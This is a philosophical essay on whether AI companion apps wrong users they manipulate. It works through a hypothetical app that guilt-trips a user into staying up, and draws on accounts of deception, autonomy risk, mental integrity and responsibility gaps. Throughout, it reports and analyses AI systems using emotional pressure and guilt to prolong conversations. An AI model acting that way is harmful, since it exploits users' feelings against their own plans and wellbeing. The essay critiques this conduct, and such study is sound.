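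AI may weaken both protections. It can produce enormous amounts of personalised content, and future systems may be able to persuade people very effectively without saying anything that would count as dishonest in a person. People may also come to rely on AI without checking it. Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that an app could easily route him past particular billboards. He therefore argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people.

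Strict rules against deception may also be less burdensome when they apply to software. A ban on every small deception would be unbearable for people, because it would forbid even polite lies about a host's cooking. Tarsney quotes Evans and colleagues, who suggest that protecting an AI system's "right to lie" may matter less than protecting a person's, and that checking AI systems could be cheaper because much of the work can be automated.

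#### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney wants a standard that people can apply without first deciding whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. He first defines "semi-ideal conditions". A person is in these conditions if she has been presented with all the available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Information is available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. The person needn't be perfectly rational.

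Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. Tarsney uses "misleading" to cover both.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that a used car will need major repairs within a year. With all the available information and time to think, she would put it at 60%. A chatbot's statement that raises her estimate to 70% isn't deceptive, because it leaves her 10 points from 60% instead of 20. A statement that raises it to 90% or lowers it to 30% is deceptive, because either one leaves her 30 points away.

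For choices, Tarsney compares what a statement tends to make a person do with what she would have done without it. The woman in the farewell case would have gone to bed without the app's plea. If she would regard staying up as worse once she had the information and had thought about it, the plea is manipulative, whatever the app or the company intended.

The standard depends on what she would endorse rather than what is good for her. A chatbot that exaggerates the benefits of exercise to get her running would be deceptive even if the running did her good. Tarsney wants to avoid letting developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe and value.

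One problem is that the definition counts only public information. Suppose a company has unpublished records showing that people who stay up with its app regret it the next morning. If the woman couldn't learn this from public sources, she might endorse staying even in semi-ideal conditions. A company could then make its app look less manipulative by keeping its research secret.

Another problem is that the definition depends on the outcome of the influence and ignores the method. Suppose an app makes a man feel groundlessly guilty until he phones his brother, and on reflection he is glad he did. The message may be deceptive about whether he had done anything wrong, but it isn't manipulative on Tarsney's definition. Most people would call it manipulative, just as they would say that Irving manipulated Tonya for her own good. The definition works better as a test for dangerous output, which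 is mainly how Tarsney offers it, than as an account of what manipulation is.

To apply the test directly, researchers would have to compare what people choose without the system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse in close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context to them. He also suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry the prompt that produced it. This would expose a designer who had told the companion to be clingy, but it would not expose the guilt trip in the farewell case, because no prompt contained an instruction for it.

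#### Stricter doesn't mean worse

A stricter standard for AI doesn't imply that each act of AI manipulation is a worse wrong. Countries set lower alcohol limits for pilots than for drivers because a plane crash can kill hundreds of people, not because pilots who drink are worse people than drivers who do. Strawson and Tarsney can therefore both be right. A sister who knowingly exploits the woman's guilt usually does something worse to her than the app does, but preventing the app's guilt trips may be more urgent because the app could send them to millions of people.

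### Are users betrayed or only mistaken?

In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never taken responsibility for their timekeeping.

A user can rely on a companion app to be there at midnight. Many users seem to go further and trust it as they would a friend. But if the app can't care about them or accept a confidence, it can't betray them, and they are instead mistaken about what kind of thing they have confided in.

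A companion app doesn't have to make false claims for its user to be wrong about the whole relationship. It could give accurate answers about the weather, history and medicine while the user mistakenly believes it is a friend or therapist. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the consequences of such beliefs separately from deception by misleading content.

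Some users aren't straightforwardly mistaken. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, draw on Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", which is subtle, ordinary and partly the user's own doing. A woman may know that her companion is software and still say goodnight to it because she enjoys the conversation more that way. Narwane and colleagues suggest adding friction to these interactions, including by making users more aware of what is happening.

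Playing along with a pretence doesn't mean accepting whatever happens next. A theatre audience helps a conjuror deceive it, but hasn't agreed to let him pick its pockets. Similarly, a woman who enjoys pretending that her AI companion misses her hasn't agreed to let a company exploit the pretence to keep her awake.

A company that sells a companion app can betray its users even if the app itself can't. Patricia Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A company that sells an app as a confidant invites users to tell the app things they wouldn't tell a search engine. If the company then trains the app to use what they say to keep them talking, it breaks the terms it offered, even if every user understood that the app was software. A company that sold the same model as a writing tool and warned people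 not to confide in it would have a better defence.

Klenk mentions the "update blues", the loss or grief that people can feel when a company changes their chatbot's software. This grief is real, but it doesn't prove that the company betrayed them, since people also grieve for houses they have had to leave. The company would come closer to betraying its users if it had encouraged them to depend on the chatbot and then changed it without warning.

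### How people judge harm done by machines

Bigman and Gray (2018) explain that people often think morality requires a full human mind, one that can both think and feel. Gray's earlier research suggests that people who see suffering also look for a mind that caused it. In a study by Gray and Wegner (2010), participants read about a family whose picnic was interrupted by a flood. Participants were most inclined to attribute the flood to God when the family died and there was no human culprit. This suggests that people harmed by software may also look for someone to blame.

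But people may be less angry at being manipulated by a machine than by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reported eight studies run before ChatGPT existed. In one, 770 people read about a company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage averaged 73.4 when the specialist gave the ratings and 61.1 when the algorithm did. They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically explained the difference in outrage.

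Bigman and colleagues added participants because the result wasn't significant in their initial sample of 240, which is a reason for some caution. But five further studies found the same pattern for discrimination by race, age or gender.

In another study, participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when they could connect it to people with a bad motive. Among those who read that it came from a company known for being hostile to women, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human who discriminated. The average was 5.52 among those who read nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 among those who read that the programmers came from a company that treated women well.

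The evidence on how people judge companies is mixed. In one study, participants were no less outraged at a company when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. In other studies, participants judged the company less harshly or were less likely to find it legally liable when an algorithm was involved.

Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the weaker outrage at algorithms. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and at the algorithm. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite pattern for perceived motives. Across its four studies, with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. How people judge an algorithm's motives may therefore depend on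 details of the scenario that researchers haven't yet identified.

Chatbots may attract blame more easily than hiring software because they seem more like people. In three studies published in December 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI system more for moral transgressions when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Joo also warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

These studies are good evidence of how people react, but they don't settle whether manipulation by a machine is less wrong. People are usually far angrier at a drunk driver who kills a child than at one who gets home safely by luck, yet many philosophers think the two drivers are equally blameworthy. Similarly, weaker outrage at software may correctly reflect the absence of ill will, or it may show that people overlook the company's disregard when no individual looks guilty. Deciding between these explanations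 requires a moral argument about how much ill will matters, such as Strawson's.

Such reactions can also change even when the user is treated the same way. If people blame a chatbot more when it seems to have a mind, a company might be able to divert blame from itself by giving its chatbot a name, a birthday and a favourite film. The woman would still lose as much sleep, and the company would have done no more to prevent it.

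## Is anyone wronged if nobody meant to wrong them?

Whether people are angry at a chatbot doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged them. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of "harm". In the first, anything that sets back a person's interests harms her, where her interests are the things she has a stake in, such as her health or savings. In the second, she suffers harm only when someone sets back her interests wrongfully. A storm that blows a tree through a greenhouse harms the gardener only in the first sense, but a neighbour who carelessly fells the tree onto it harms her in both.

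Setbacks and wrongs can also occur separately when people are involved. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery suffers a setback, but his rival hasn't wronged him. A walker who crosses a farmer's field against the farmer's wishes wrongs the farmer, even if the field isn't damaged.

The farewell case contains a setback, though it may be very small on a single evening. Feinberg didn't count every unpleasant feeling as a harm, because a passing ache or a moment of embarrassment usually doesn't set back a person's interests. One bout of guilt and twenty minutes of lost sleep may be no more serious. Losing that much sleep every night, however, would set back her interests in her health and in being fit for work.

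It is less clear that the woman was wronged, and this affects what she can ask for. She is entitled to demand an apology and some kind of repair if someone has wronged her, but if she has only had bad luck, she can hope that other people will help her.

### The argument that nobody wronged her

Someone who thinks the woman has only had bad luck could argue like this:

1. To wrong a person is to violate a duty that one owes her.
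2. Only moral agents have duties.
3. The app is not a moral agent.
4. No human being and no company violated a duty to the woman.
5. So nobody wronged her.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise is close to a definition and fits ordinary cases well. One could still object that it makes a person's complaint depend on finding a culprit, when some social arrangements seem unjust even though everyone in them follows the rules.

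The second premise is also hard to deny. When people say that a dog "knows it isn't allowed" on the sofa, they mean that they have trained it to stay off. The third could become false if someone builds software that understands why it shouldn't make people feel guilty. The tests for intention described earlier don't show that any current companion app understands this.

The remaining claim is that no human or company violated a duty. Its main support, that nobody meant to make the woman feel guilty, is weak because people can violate duties without meaning to.

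### Carelessness

Suppose a pharmacist is thinking about her holiday and puts the wrong tablets in a bottle. The customer takes them and spends two days in hospital. She meant him no harm, but she owed it to him to be careful and wasn't, so she wronged him.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon go further and argue that an agent's intentions seldom decide whether an act is permissible, even when the agent has definite ones. In a 1991 paper on self-defence, Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory in a town that also has a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know what the bombs would do and whether anything could justify that.

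Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) argues that intention nevertheless seems so important because people confuse whether an act is permissible with what a person's reasons for doing it show about him. For example, a man who pulls a child out of a pond only to get his picture in the newspaper has done what he ought to do, even though his motive is a reason to think less of him.

A company deciding whether to reward long conversations in training is in a position like the pilot's. To judge whether this is permissible, it has to find out what the training would do to users. It can't tell by checking that its staff have no ill will toward them.

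#### Is manipulation an exception?

Intention does seem to matter in manipulation. Suppose a man tells a departing guest that his flat always feels empty when people leave. She has nothing to complain about if he is only saying how he feels, but he is manipulating her if he says it because the same remark got last week's guest to stay. His words have the same effect in both cases, and only his purpose differs.

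Scanlon can accept this, because he allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility, for instance when people are entitled to expect a certain attitude from someone. If a host confesses something to a guest as a way of influencing her, he breaks the understanding on which she listened to him. His purpose matters because she was entitled to assume he was simply confiding in her as a friend.

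The exception shows at most that the company didn't wrong the woman by manipulating her. It could still have wronged her in another way, just as a driver who kills a cyclist while reading a text message has wronged him without murdering him. Klenk would also deny that manipulation is much of an exception, since he describes it as a kind of negligence, a failure to take enough care to reveal reasons to people.

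Critics would still have to show that the company was careless. As with recklessness, that depends largely on whether it looked for guilt trips.

### Putting people's autonomy at risk

Graff turns the idea of negligence into a general account of online influence. On his autonomy risk view, online influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably creates a risk of undermining someone's personal autonomy and the influencer can refrain from it.

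He compares such influence to exposing people to asbestos. Doctors often can't tell whether a particular cancer came from the asbestos in a particular building, and some people who breathe in the fibres never fall ill. But whoever was responsible for the asbestos still put everyone exposed to it at undue risk. Similarly, a critic of the companion app wouldn't need to prove that its message changed what the woman did that night.

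This makes a company's wrongdoing easier to establish, but it also means more people can complain. If exposing someone to the risk is enough to wrong them, the company wrongs even a user who laughs at the plea and goes to bed on time. Similarly, a tenant who moved out before anyone found the asbestos can reasonably be angry with the landlord, though she has less to be compensated for than a tenant who fell ill.

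#### Two parts of autonomy

Graff divides personal autonomy into two parts. First, a person must be able to act for good reasons and do so often enough. Second, her decisions must fit her wider commitments and plans, so that the reasons she acts on are in some sense her own. An influence can undermine either part by damaging her abilities or by creating conditions in which even someone with those abilities can't be expected to use them well.

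| | Acting for good reasons | Acting in line with her own commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to her abilities | Makes her worse at telling true claims from false ones | Lowers the self-esteem she needs to stick to a plan |
| Bad conditions for using them | Presents a falsehood as a reason | Tempts her while a passing mood makes a reason seem stronger than it is |

The companion's plea creates bad conditions of both kinds. It presents the app's loneliness as a reason to stay, although the app may well not be lonely. It also makes her feel guilty, and while the guilt lasts, her plan to sleep seems less important.

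The second part of autonomy allows Graff to object to influence that contains no falsehood. Suppose Alice, the invented user whose feed led her to concert tickets when she felt left out, had planned to spend her free evenings learning French. If she would enjoy the concert, she has a good reason to go, and going once doesn't harm her autonomy. But if the feed leads her to go out this way three evenings a week, she never learns French, and she may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone curious about languages.

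One difficulty is that people sometimes ought to change their plans. Graff discusses a man who has chosen to support a wildlife fund after thinking for a long time about which charity to support. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children to him in vivid detail. Graff thinks the acquaintance does something pro tanto wrong. Many people would disagree, because hearing about the children might make the man see that he chose badly. Graff allows that autonomous people revise their commitments in response to new insights, so he needs a way to distinguish influences that lead someone to reconsider a plan from those that merely distract him from it.

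#### Ordinary advertising

Shops often influence people in passing moods. A supermarket puts chocolate beside the till, where tired shoppers have to wait. Predictably, some of them are trying to eat less sugar and will give in. The supermarket could easily put batteries there instead, so it seems to meet both conditions.

The second condition excludes almost nothing. Even a search engine, which has to put its results in some order, doesn't have to use the order that best exploits its users' moods. So the first condition has to distinguish the chocolate from the companion app, and it can do so only by degree. Graff says influence is a problem when it is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, and he cares more about patterns of choices than single ones.

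The difference in degree can be large. Suppose a poster gets a woman to abandon her plans one evening in a hundred, or about 4 evenings a year. A companion app that pleads with her every night and succeeds two times in five would change 146 evenings a year. On this view, the chocolate and the poster may still be slightly wrong. That isn't absurd, since some countries restrict sweets at supermarket tills, but it means the view can't draw a sharp line, and Graff acknowledges that he doesn't have one.

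Nys and Engelen object to accounts like this one because people often choose badly even when no company influences them. Hunger, heat and tiredness all affect what they do. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so he only has to show that algorithms reduce it more than everyday life does. He argues that algorithms can detect moods from signs most people would miss, such as how someone moves a cursor. He adds that they exploit a mood whenever that is profitable, while a decent friend who noticed it would do so only for something important.

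To show that such detection is possible, Graff cites an internal Facebook document that a newspaper obtained in 2017, which claimed that the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. The evidence of lasting damage is weaker, and Graff describes findings about social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. His argument is therefore strongest where researchers have directly measured an effect on choices, as De Freitas and colleagues did for manipulative goodbyes.

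#### Risks that nobody could foresee

A company can foresee a risk without predicting the exact problem. A father who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen can't know whether she will find the knives or the stove, but he can tell that leaving her there is dangerous. Similarly, a company may not guess that its model will learn to use guilt, but it may still foresee that rewarding long conversations will favour whatever keeps people talking, including exploiting their weaknesses.

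But some risks are unforeseeable. Suppose the company tests its app on ten thousand volunteers and finds no guilt trips. After launch, it discovers that the app guilt-trips only people who have mentioned a recent death in the family, which none of the volunteers had. Because the company couldn't have foreseen this, the first condition fails, and the autonomy risk view doesn't condemn the influence. The company is like a builder who used asbestos before anyone had reason to suspect it was dangerous.

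This seems right about what the company should have done, given what it could know, but it offers nothing to a bereaved user who has spent a month of evenings comforting an app.

### A right over one's own mind

Perhaps she has a claim against the company that doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson describes a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hall. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch releases a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks the man infringed his neighbour's claim against being harmed, even though he is not at fault.

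If people have a similar claim over their minds, a company could infringe it without being careless. Whether people have such a claim is a newer question. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas, 2024) defends such a right with an invented case. Your housemate Lucien has been a little gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and stimulate his brain, which lifts his mood for a week and has no other effect.

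You seem to have wronged Lucien, even though he feels better. You gave him no chance to refuse, but Douglas thinks this only partly explains the wrong, because we often affect people's minds without giving them that chance. Someone who compliments a stranger's clothes changes the stranger's mood without asking first, and doesn't wrong him. Douglas concludes that we have a right against interference with our minds, much like our right against interference with our bodies.

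*Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) compares two cases to distinguish interference with the mind from interference with the body. In the first, a barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a customer's coffee because the customer looks sad. In the second, the drug is a mild asthma medicine and the customer sounds wheezy. Both drugs interfere with the body to about the same extent, yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way, which a right over one's own mind would explain.

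#### Does the right cover guilt trips?

The companion app uses sentences, not electrodes or drugs, but Douglas argues in his 2026 book *Protecting Minds* that psychological influence can also infringe the right if it works through a process that does not respond to reasons for or against the change. His examples include subliminal images and loot boxes, packets of random prizes that keep people playing a video game.

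A guilt trip is harder to classify than a loot box, because the woman has to understand the message before it can affect her. Suppose she reminds herself that the app has no feelings, and her guilt disappears. Then her guilt was a response to something she took to be a reason, and the problem is that the app misled her. But suppose she is sure the app isn't lonely and feels just as guilty anyway. Her guilt is then much less sensitive to reasons, and the message affects her more like a loot box does. On Douglas's account, the message is more likely to infringe her right in the second case.

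Other versions of the right would give different answers. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* describes one version as control over what happens to one's own mind. Taken literally, this would cover far too much, since people don't control how they feel when a stranger insults them or a friend gives them bad news. *The Right to Mental Autonomy Its Nature and Scope* instead analyses the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons. That version would protect her from every nonrational influence on her thinking, possibly including the plea, even if her guilt soon fades.

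The size of the interference also matters. Douglas doesn't think trivial interferences must infringe the right, just as waving your hand and making the hairs on someone's arm quiver doesn't infringe his right over his body. He suggests that an interference may be larger when it affects a more important mental state (Page 99 Test, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, 2026). By this standard, a gradual change in what the woman believes she owes to other people would be much more important than a minute of guilt about an app.

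#### Rights without fault

Douglas says that you have a right against some treatment if another person owes you a pro tanto duty not to treat you that way. He counts a mental interference as infringing your right if it is nontrivial and you haven't waived or forfeited the right. These conditions don't include intention or fault, so they could be combined with Thomson's view that a blameless person can infringe a claim.

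The combination would still need an agent. A boulder that rolls onto a farmer's land doesn't trespass, because boulders have no duty to stay off it. If the app alone interfered with the woman's mind, nobody infringed her right. But the company made the app, runs it and sends her the replies, so the company is at least as closely connected to her guilt as the man in Thomson's example is to his neighbour's burns.

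Many people will reject Thomson's verdict about the man. However careful he had been, he could not have known to leave the switch alone that evening, so it seems strange to say he had a duty to. The disagreement is about whether our duties depend on the facts or on the evidence we have. Those who think duties depend on the evidence will say that the neighbour was very unlucky. They may still feel that the man should offer to help with the medical bills before a stranger does, but they will explain this as decency or as a fair way to share a loss.

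#### Starting with the user

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Geoff Keeling and Christopher Burr begin with what happens to users because they doubt that software has intentions. They define mental integrity by three things people need to make authentic choices: worthwhile options, a reasonably accurate picture of their situation, and values that match what is actually good for them, given who they are and their relationships with others. On their account, software coerces people when it restricts their options, deceives them when it distorts their picture of the situation, and manipulates them when it shifts their values away from what is good for them.

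Their main example is Charlie, a single mother who has bipolar disorder and a history of behavioural addiction. A friend invites her to an online casino because they will each get a free £50 bet. She loses £100 and decides to stop. The next morning, software picks an email offering her a £25 bet to win the money back. She wins it back, and as she moves her cursor to close the window, another free bet appears. She keeps playing and eventually loses £250. Keeling and Burr think the software undermines all three conditions in this story, starting with the friend's values when it tempts him to invite her.

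The example shows that we can say a lot about what went wrong without examining anyone's motives. The same technology can also be used well. Keeling and Burr imagine a second casino that uses its predictions about problem gamblers to show them advertisements for free mental health services.

But damage to these conditions doesn't always mean that somebody has wronged the person. Keeling and Burr say that severe anxiety can distort how someone sees the consequences of her choices, and anxiety can arise without anyone causing it. Their account identifies what the user has lost. To show that the casino or the companion company *wronged* her, they also need to show that it had a duty not to take this from her, such as the duty that Douglas's right would supply. People can also disagree about which values are good for her, and a company could exploit that disagreement by claiming that late-night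 conversation is good for lonely people.

### Injustice in a structure

Iris Marion Young thought that people can suffer injustice even when nobody has treated them wrongly. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Sandy looks for a flat near her job but can't afford one. She buys a car so that she can live further away, and finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent her savings on the car, so she and her two children may become homeless.

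Everyone Sandy deals with may have been polite and law-abiding. Young argues that landlords, developers, planners and buyers together put many people in positions like hers by pursuing ordinary aims under accepted rules. She calls this structural injustice, which occurs when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means to develop their abilities, while giving others many opportunities.

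Companion apps could be part of such a structure. Suppose competition drives out the apps that let people log off without pressure, as it drove out the gyms that made cancelling easy, and the people who use the remaining apps most are lonely. These users could end up having to choose between solitude and software that uses guilt to keep them from leaving, even if no company was careless by the industry's standards.

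#### Hayek's objection

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust. In a market, prices and incomes result from the decisions of millions of people, and nobody decides how much each person ends up with. He therefore thought that calling the result unjust was a mistake, like calling it unjust that one valley gets less rain than another. If one person cheats another, the cheating is still unjust.

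This is a serious objection to inferring an injustice directly from a bad pattern. Loneliness, for example, is distributed very unevenly, but that alone doesn't show that anyone has acted unjustly.

It is much less effective in the farewell case. Hayek distinguished orders that grow without a plan from organisations that somebody directs. A language, a market or a price system is the first kind, but a company directs its training run by picking the model, the data and the reward. The result surprised the company, but it came from a process the company controlled.

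Hayek's view may also cover more than he wanted, because he wrote that a state of affairs can be just or unjust if we hold someone responsible for bringing it about or for *allowing* it to come about. Klenk recounts Langdon Winner's example of low underpasses that kept some classes of people from reaching desirable places for recreation. In Winner's account, the builder made them low on purpose. Suppose instead that an engineer made them low only to save concrete, and the council learned ten years later that buses carrying poorer families couldn't get through. If the council could afford to raise the underpasses but decided not to, it allowed the exclusion to continue, and its conduct can be unjust.

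A follower of Hayek could reply that governments know too little to correct such patterns without causing worse ones. That may be a good reason to reject a particular law about companion apps, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to correct.

Young's account has a different limitation. Structural injustice concerns large groups and serious threats, so one woman's lost sleep hardly qualifies by itself. And if the injustice lies in how a whole market works, she can't say to any one company, "You broke a duty you owed to me." Young can explain why it is more than bad luck that people like her end up in this position. So on Young's account, "she suffered no injustice" doesn't follow from "nobody wronged her", but this doesn't refute the argument's conclusion that nobody wronged her.

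### If nobody wronged her

Suppose all of these replies fail because the company took every reasonable care, nobody could have foreseen the risk, people have no right over their minds that a blameless company can infringe, and Hayek was right about structures. The harm to the woman is then more like storm damage than an insult, and on Strawson's view she would have no reason to resent anyone for it.

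But she would still have lost the sleep, and so would everyone else the app pleads with. People have a duty to limit the harm storms do, even though storms wrong nobody. A town that floods every spring should build a barrier, and someone who can safely pull a neighbour out of the water should do so. Harm from software is often easier to prevent than floods, because a company can retrain a model or switch it off.

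The defence also fails once the company learns that its app makes bereaved users feel guilty, because the risk is then foreseeable.

Harm can be repaired without proof that anyone was wronged. Towns often use taxes to rebuild flooded houses because it is unfair for a few families to bear the whole loss. A company could likewise refund the subscriptions of users its app had kept awake and tell them plainly what the app had been doing. It would have a stronger reason to pay than the town does, because it earned money from the use that kept them awake.

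## Who is responsible when no person meant it?

A company can compensate users for lost sleep even if nobody there deserves blame. Blame normally requires a person to meet both a control condition and a knowledge condition. To meet the control condition, she must have been able to choose what she did and to do something else instead. A driver who has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel fails this condition. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what was likely to follow or could have found out, which rules out blaming a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled it.

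Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, adds a third condition, that the person aimed at what she did. He thinks a well-organised company can meet all three, as when a chemicals firm weighs the cost of treating its waste against the harm of dumping it in a river and decides to dump it. But he excuses machines, because their designers fix the beliefs and desires behind their choices, much as a hidden manipulator would. He would therefore excuse the companion app for manipulating the woman, because its makers had, in effect, manipulated it.

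Control and knowledge must be enough to make someone responsible for carelessness. If the third condition required people to aim at the harm itself, nobody could blame a pharmacist who absent-mindedly bottled the wrong tablets.

### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody meets these conditions for some of what learning machines do. The operator of an ordinary machine has control over it because he can learn from the instructions what to expect. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

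Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering wouldn't have ruled it out either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where blame seems appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for it.

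Two of his footnotes weaken the argument. In one, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning. In the other, he admits that engineers can predict errors statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will explode is to blame if it ships the bottles anyway, even though it can't tell which customer will get hurt.

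The argument also fits the lift better than the companion app, because the lift learns while it carries passengers. A company that trains its companion in rounds and chooses which version to release can test that version before any customer uses it.

### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes a narrower problem. Insurance can compensate people whom robots injure, but it can't satisfy a wish to see someone punished. Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more and more harm. Robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because in his view that requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Even if the makers are partly to blame, a large team may share the blame among so many people that no member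 deserves a punishment to match the harm.

Danaher mainly worries that people who want to punish someone, and can't, may lose faith in the courts or pick a scapegoat. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

The evidence that people want to punish comes largely from studies of human offenders. In most of the experiments described earlier, people felt less outrage at an algorithm that discriminated than at a person who did. So a retribution gap seems more likely after a death than after a lost half-hour of sleep. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the wish to punish, arguing that the intuitions behind it are unreliable. But people can still act on unreliable intuitions, so Danaher's worry about scapegoats would remain.

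Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that such gaps are sometimes welcome, because they can relieve people of tragic choices. A doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator may suffer for it all her life, and letting a machine decide could spare her that. The argument doesn't apply to the companion company, because choosing between its users' sleep and its own revenue was not a tragic choice.

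### The case against a gap

Critics of Matthias's responsibility gap argue that people can have some control over the harm a machine does without controlling each of its actions. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander who decides whether to send out an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it kills the wrong people, even if he doesn't steer it. Likewise, the companion company chooses whether to run the app, even though it doesn't choose each reply.

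To be responsible for a harm, a company needs to foresee only the type of harm, just like a father who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless and no blame is missing, or somebody such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. They think the real question is whether the machines' risks are morally acceptable.

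Others point out that responsibility includes more than blame. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. A head teacher may have to explain a failed school trip to angry parents even if the coach company caused the failure. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks people who believe in the gap to specify when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them.

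#### How defenders can answer

A defender of the gap can reply that foresight becomes trivial if the type of harm is broad enough, since every manufacturer can foresee that something will go wrong for somebody. Foresight can be a basis for blame only if the type of harm is specific enough that the maker knows what to look for. "Some users may have a bad experience" is too broad, but "The app may use emotional pressure to prolong conversations" is specific enough, because a tester can search for such replies.

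Defenders can also accept that many people have to explain themselves and still insist that nobody deserves blame. That was the original complaint, and pointing to other forms of responsibility doesn't answer it. The indirect blame that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp offer may also be too slight for the harm, as Danaher argues.

It is harder for defenders of responsibility gaps to explain why blame seems called for when nobody has done wrong. Harm alone can't be the reason, because then every harmful flood would leave a responsibility gap. Another possible reason is that the app did something we would blame a person for. But we would blame the woman's sister for being willing to exploit guilt, and the app may have nothing that corresponds to that willingness. The feeling that someone must be to blame may just be a habit carried over from dealing with people. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility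 gaps and technology* (2025), trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much attitudes such as resentment matter.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. Roughly, an epistemic gap is a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, and a control misalignment occurs when people lack the control they ought to have. Both are common in companion apps. A user can't see who chose the training reward, and a company may have no way to notice when its app guilt-trips users, though it should.

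### The farewell case on three dates

Whether anyone is to blame for the guilt the woman felt also depends on when she felt it. Suppose the company releases its app on 1 March without foreseeing the guilt trips. On 1 May an employee reads the first logs and discovers the guilt trips. On 1 July an analyst reports that the guilt trips keep people talking, and the head of the product decides to leave them in place.

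| Date | What the company knows | Likely fault | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It has rewarded long conversations | Negligence | It tested carefully and found nothing |
| 1 May | The app makes users feel guilty | Recklessness, if it carries on | It is fixing the problem as fast as it reasonably can |
| 1 July | The guilt trips raise engagement | Something close to intention | It kept them for some other reason |

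Negligence means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed, so it depends on what careful people know at the time. In 2020 a company could perhaps have said that nobody had warned it. But in 2024 Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' approval can produce manipulation, and in 2025 De Freitas and colleagues counted how often AI companions replied manipulatively when users said goodbye. A company that released a companion in 2026 without testing how it responds to goodbyes would be negligent.

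Such a test takes little work. If only 2% of the app's replies to goodbyes induced guilt, a random sample of 200 replies would have less than a 2% chance of including none of them, since 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.018. But if the sample included no bereaved users, it could still miss guilt trips aimed only at them. The company's defence on 1 March is most plausible in that case.

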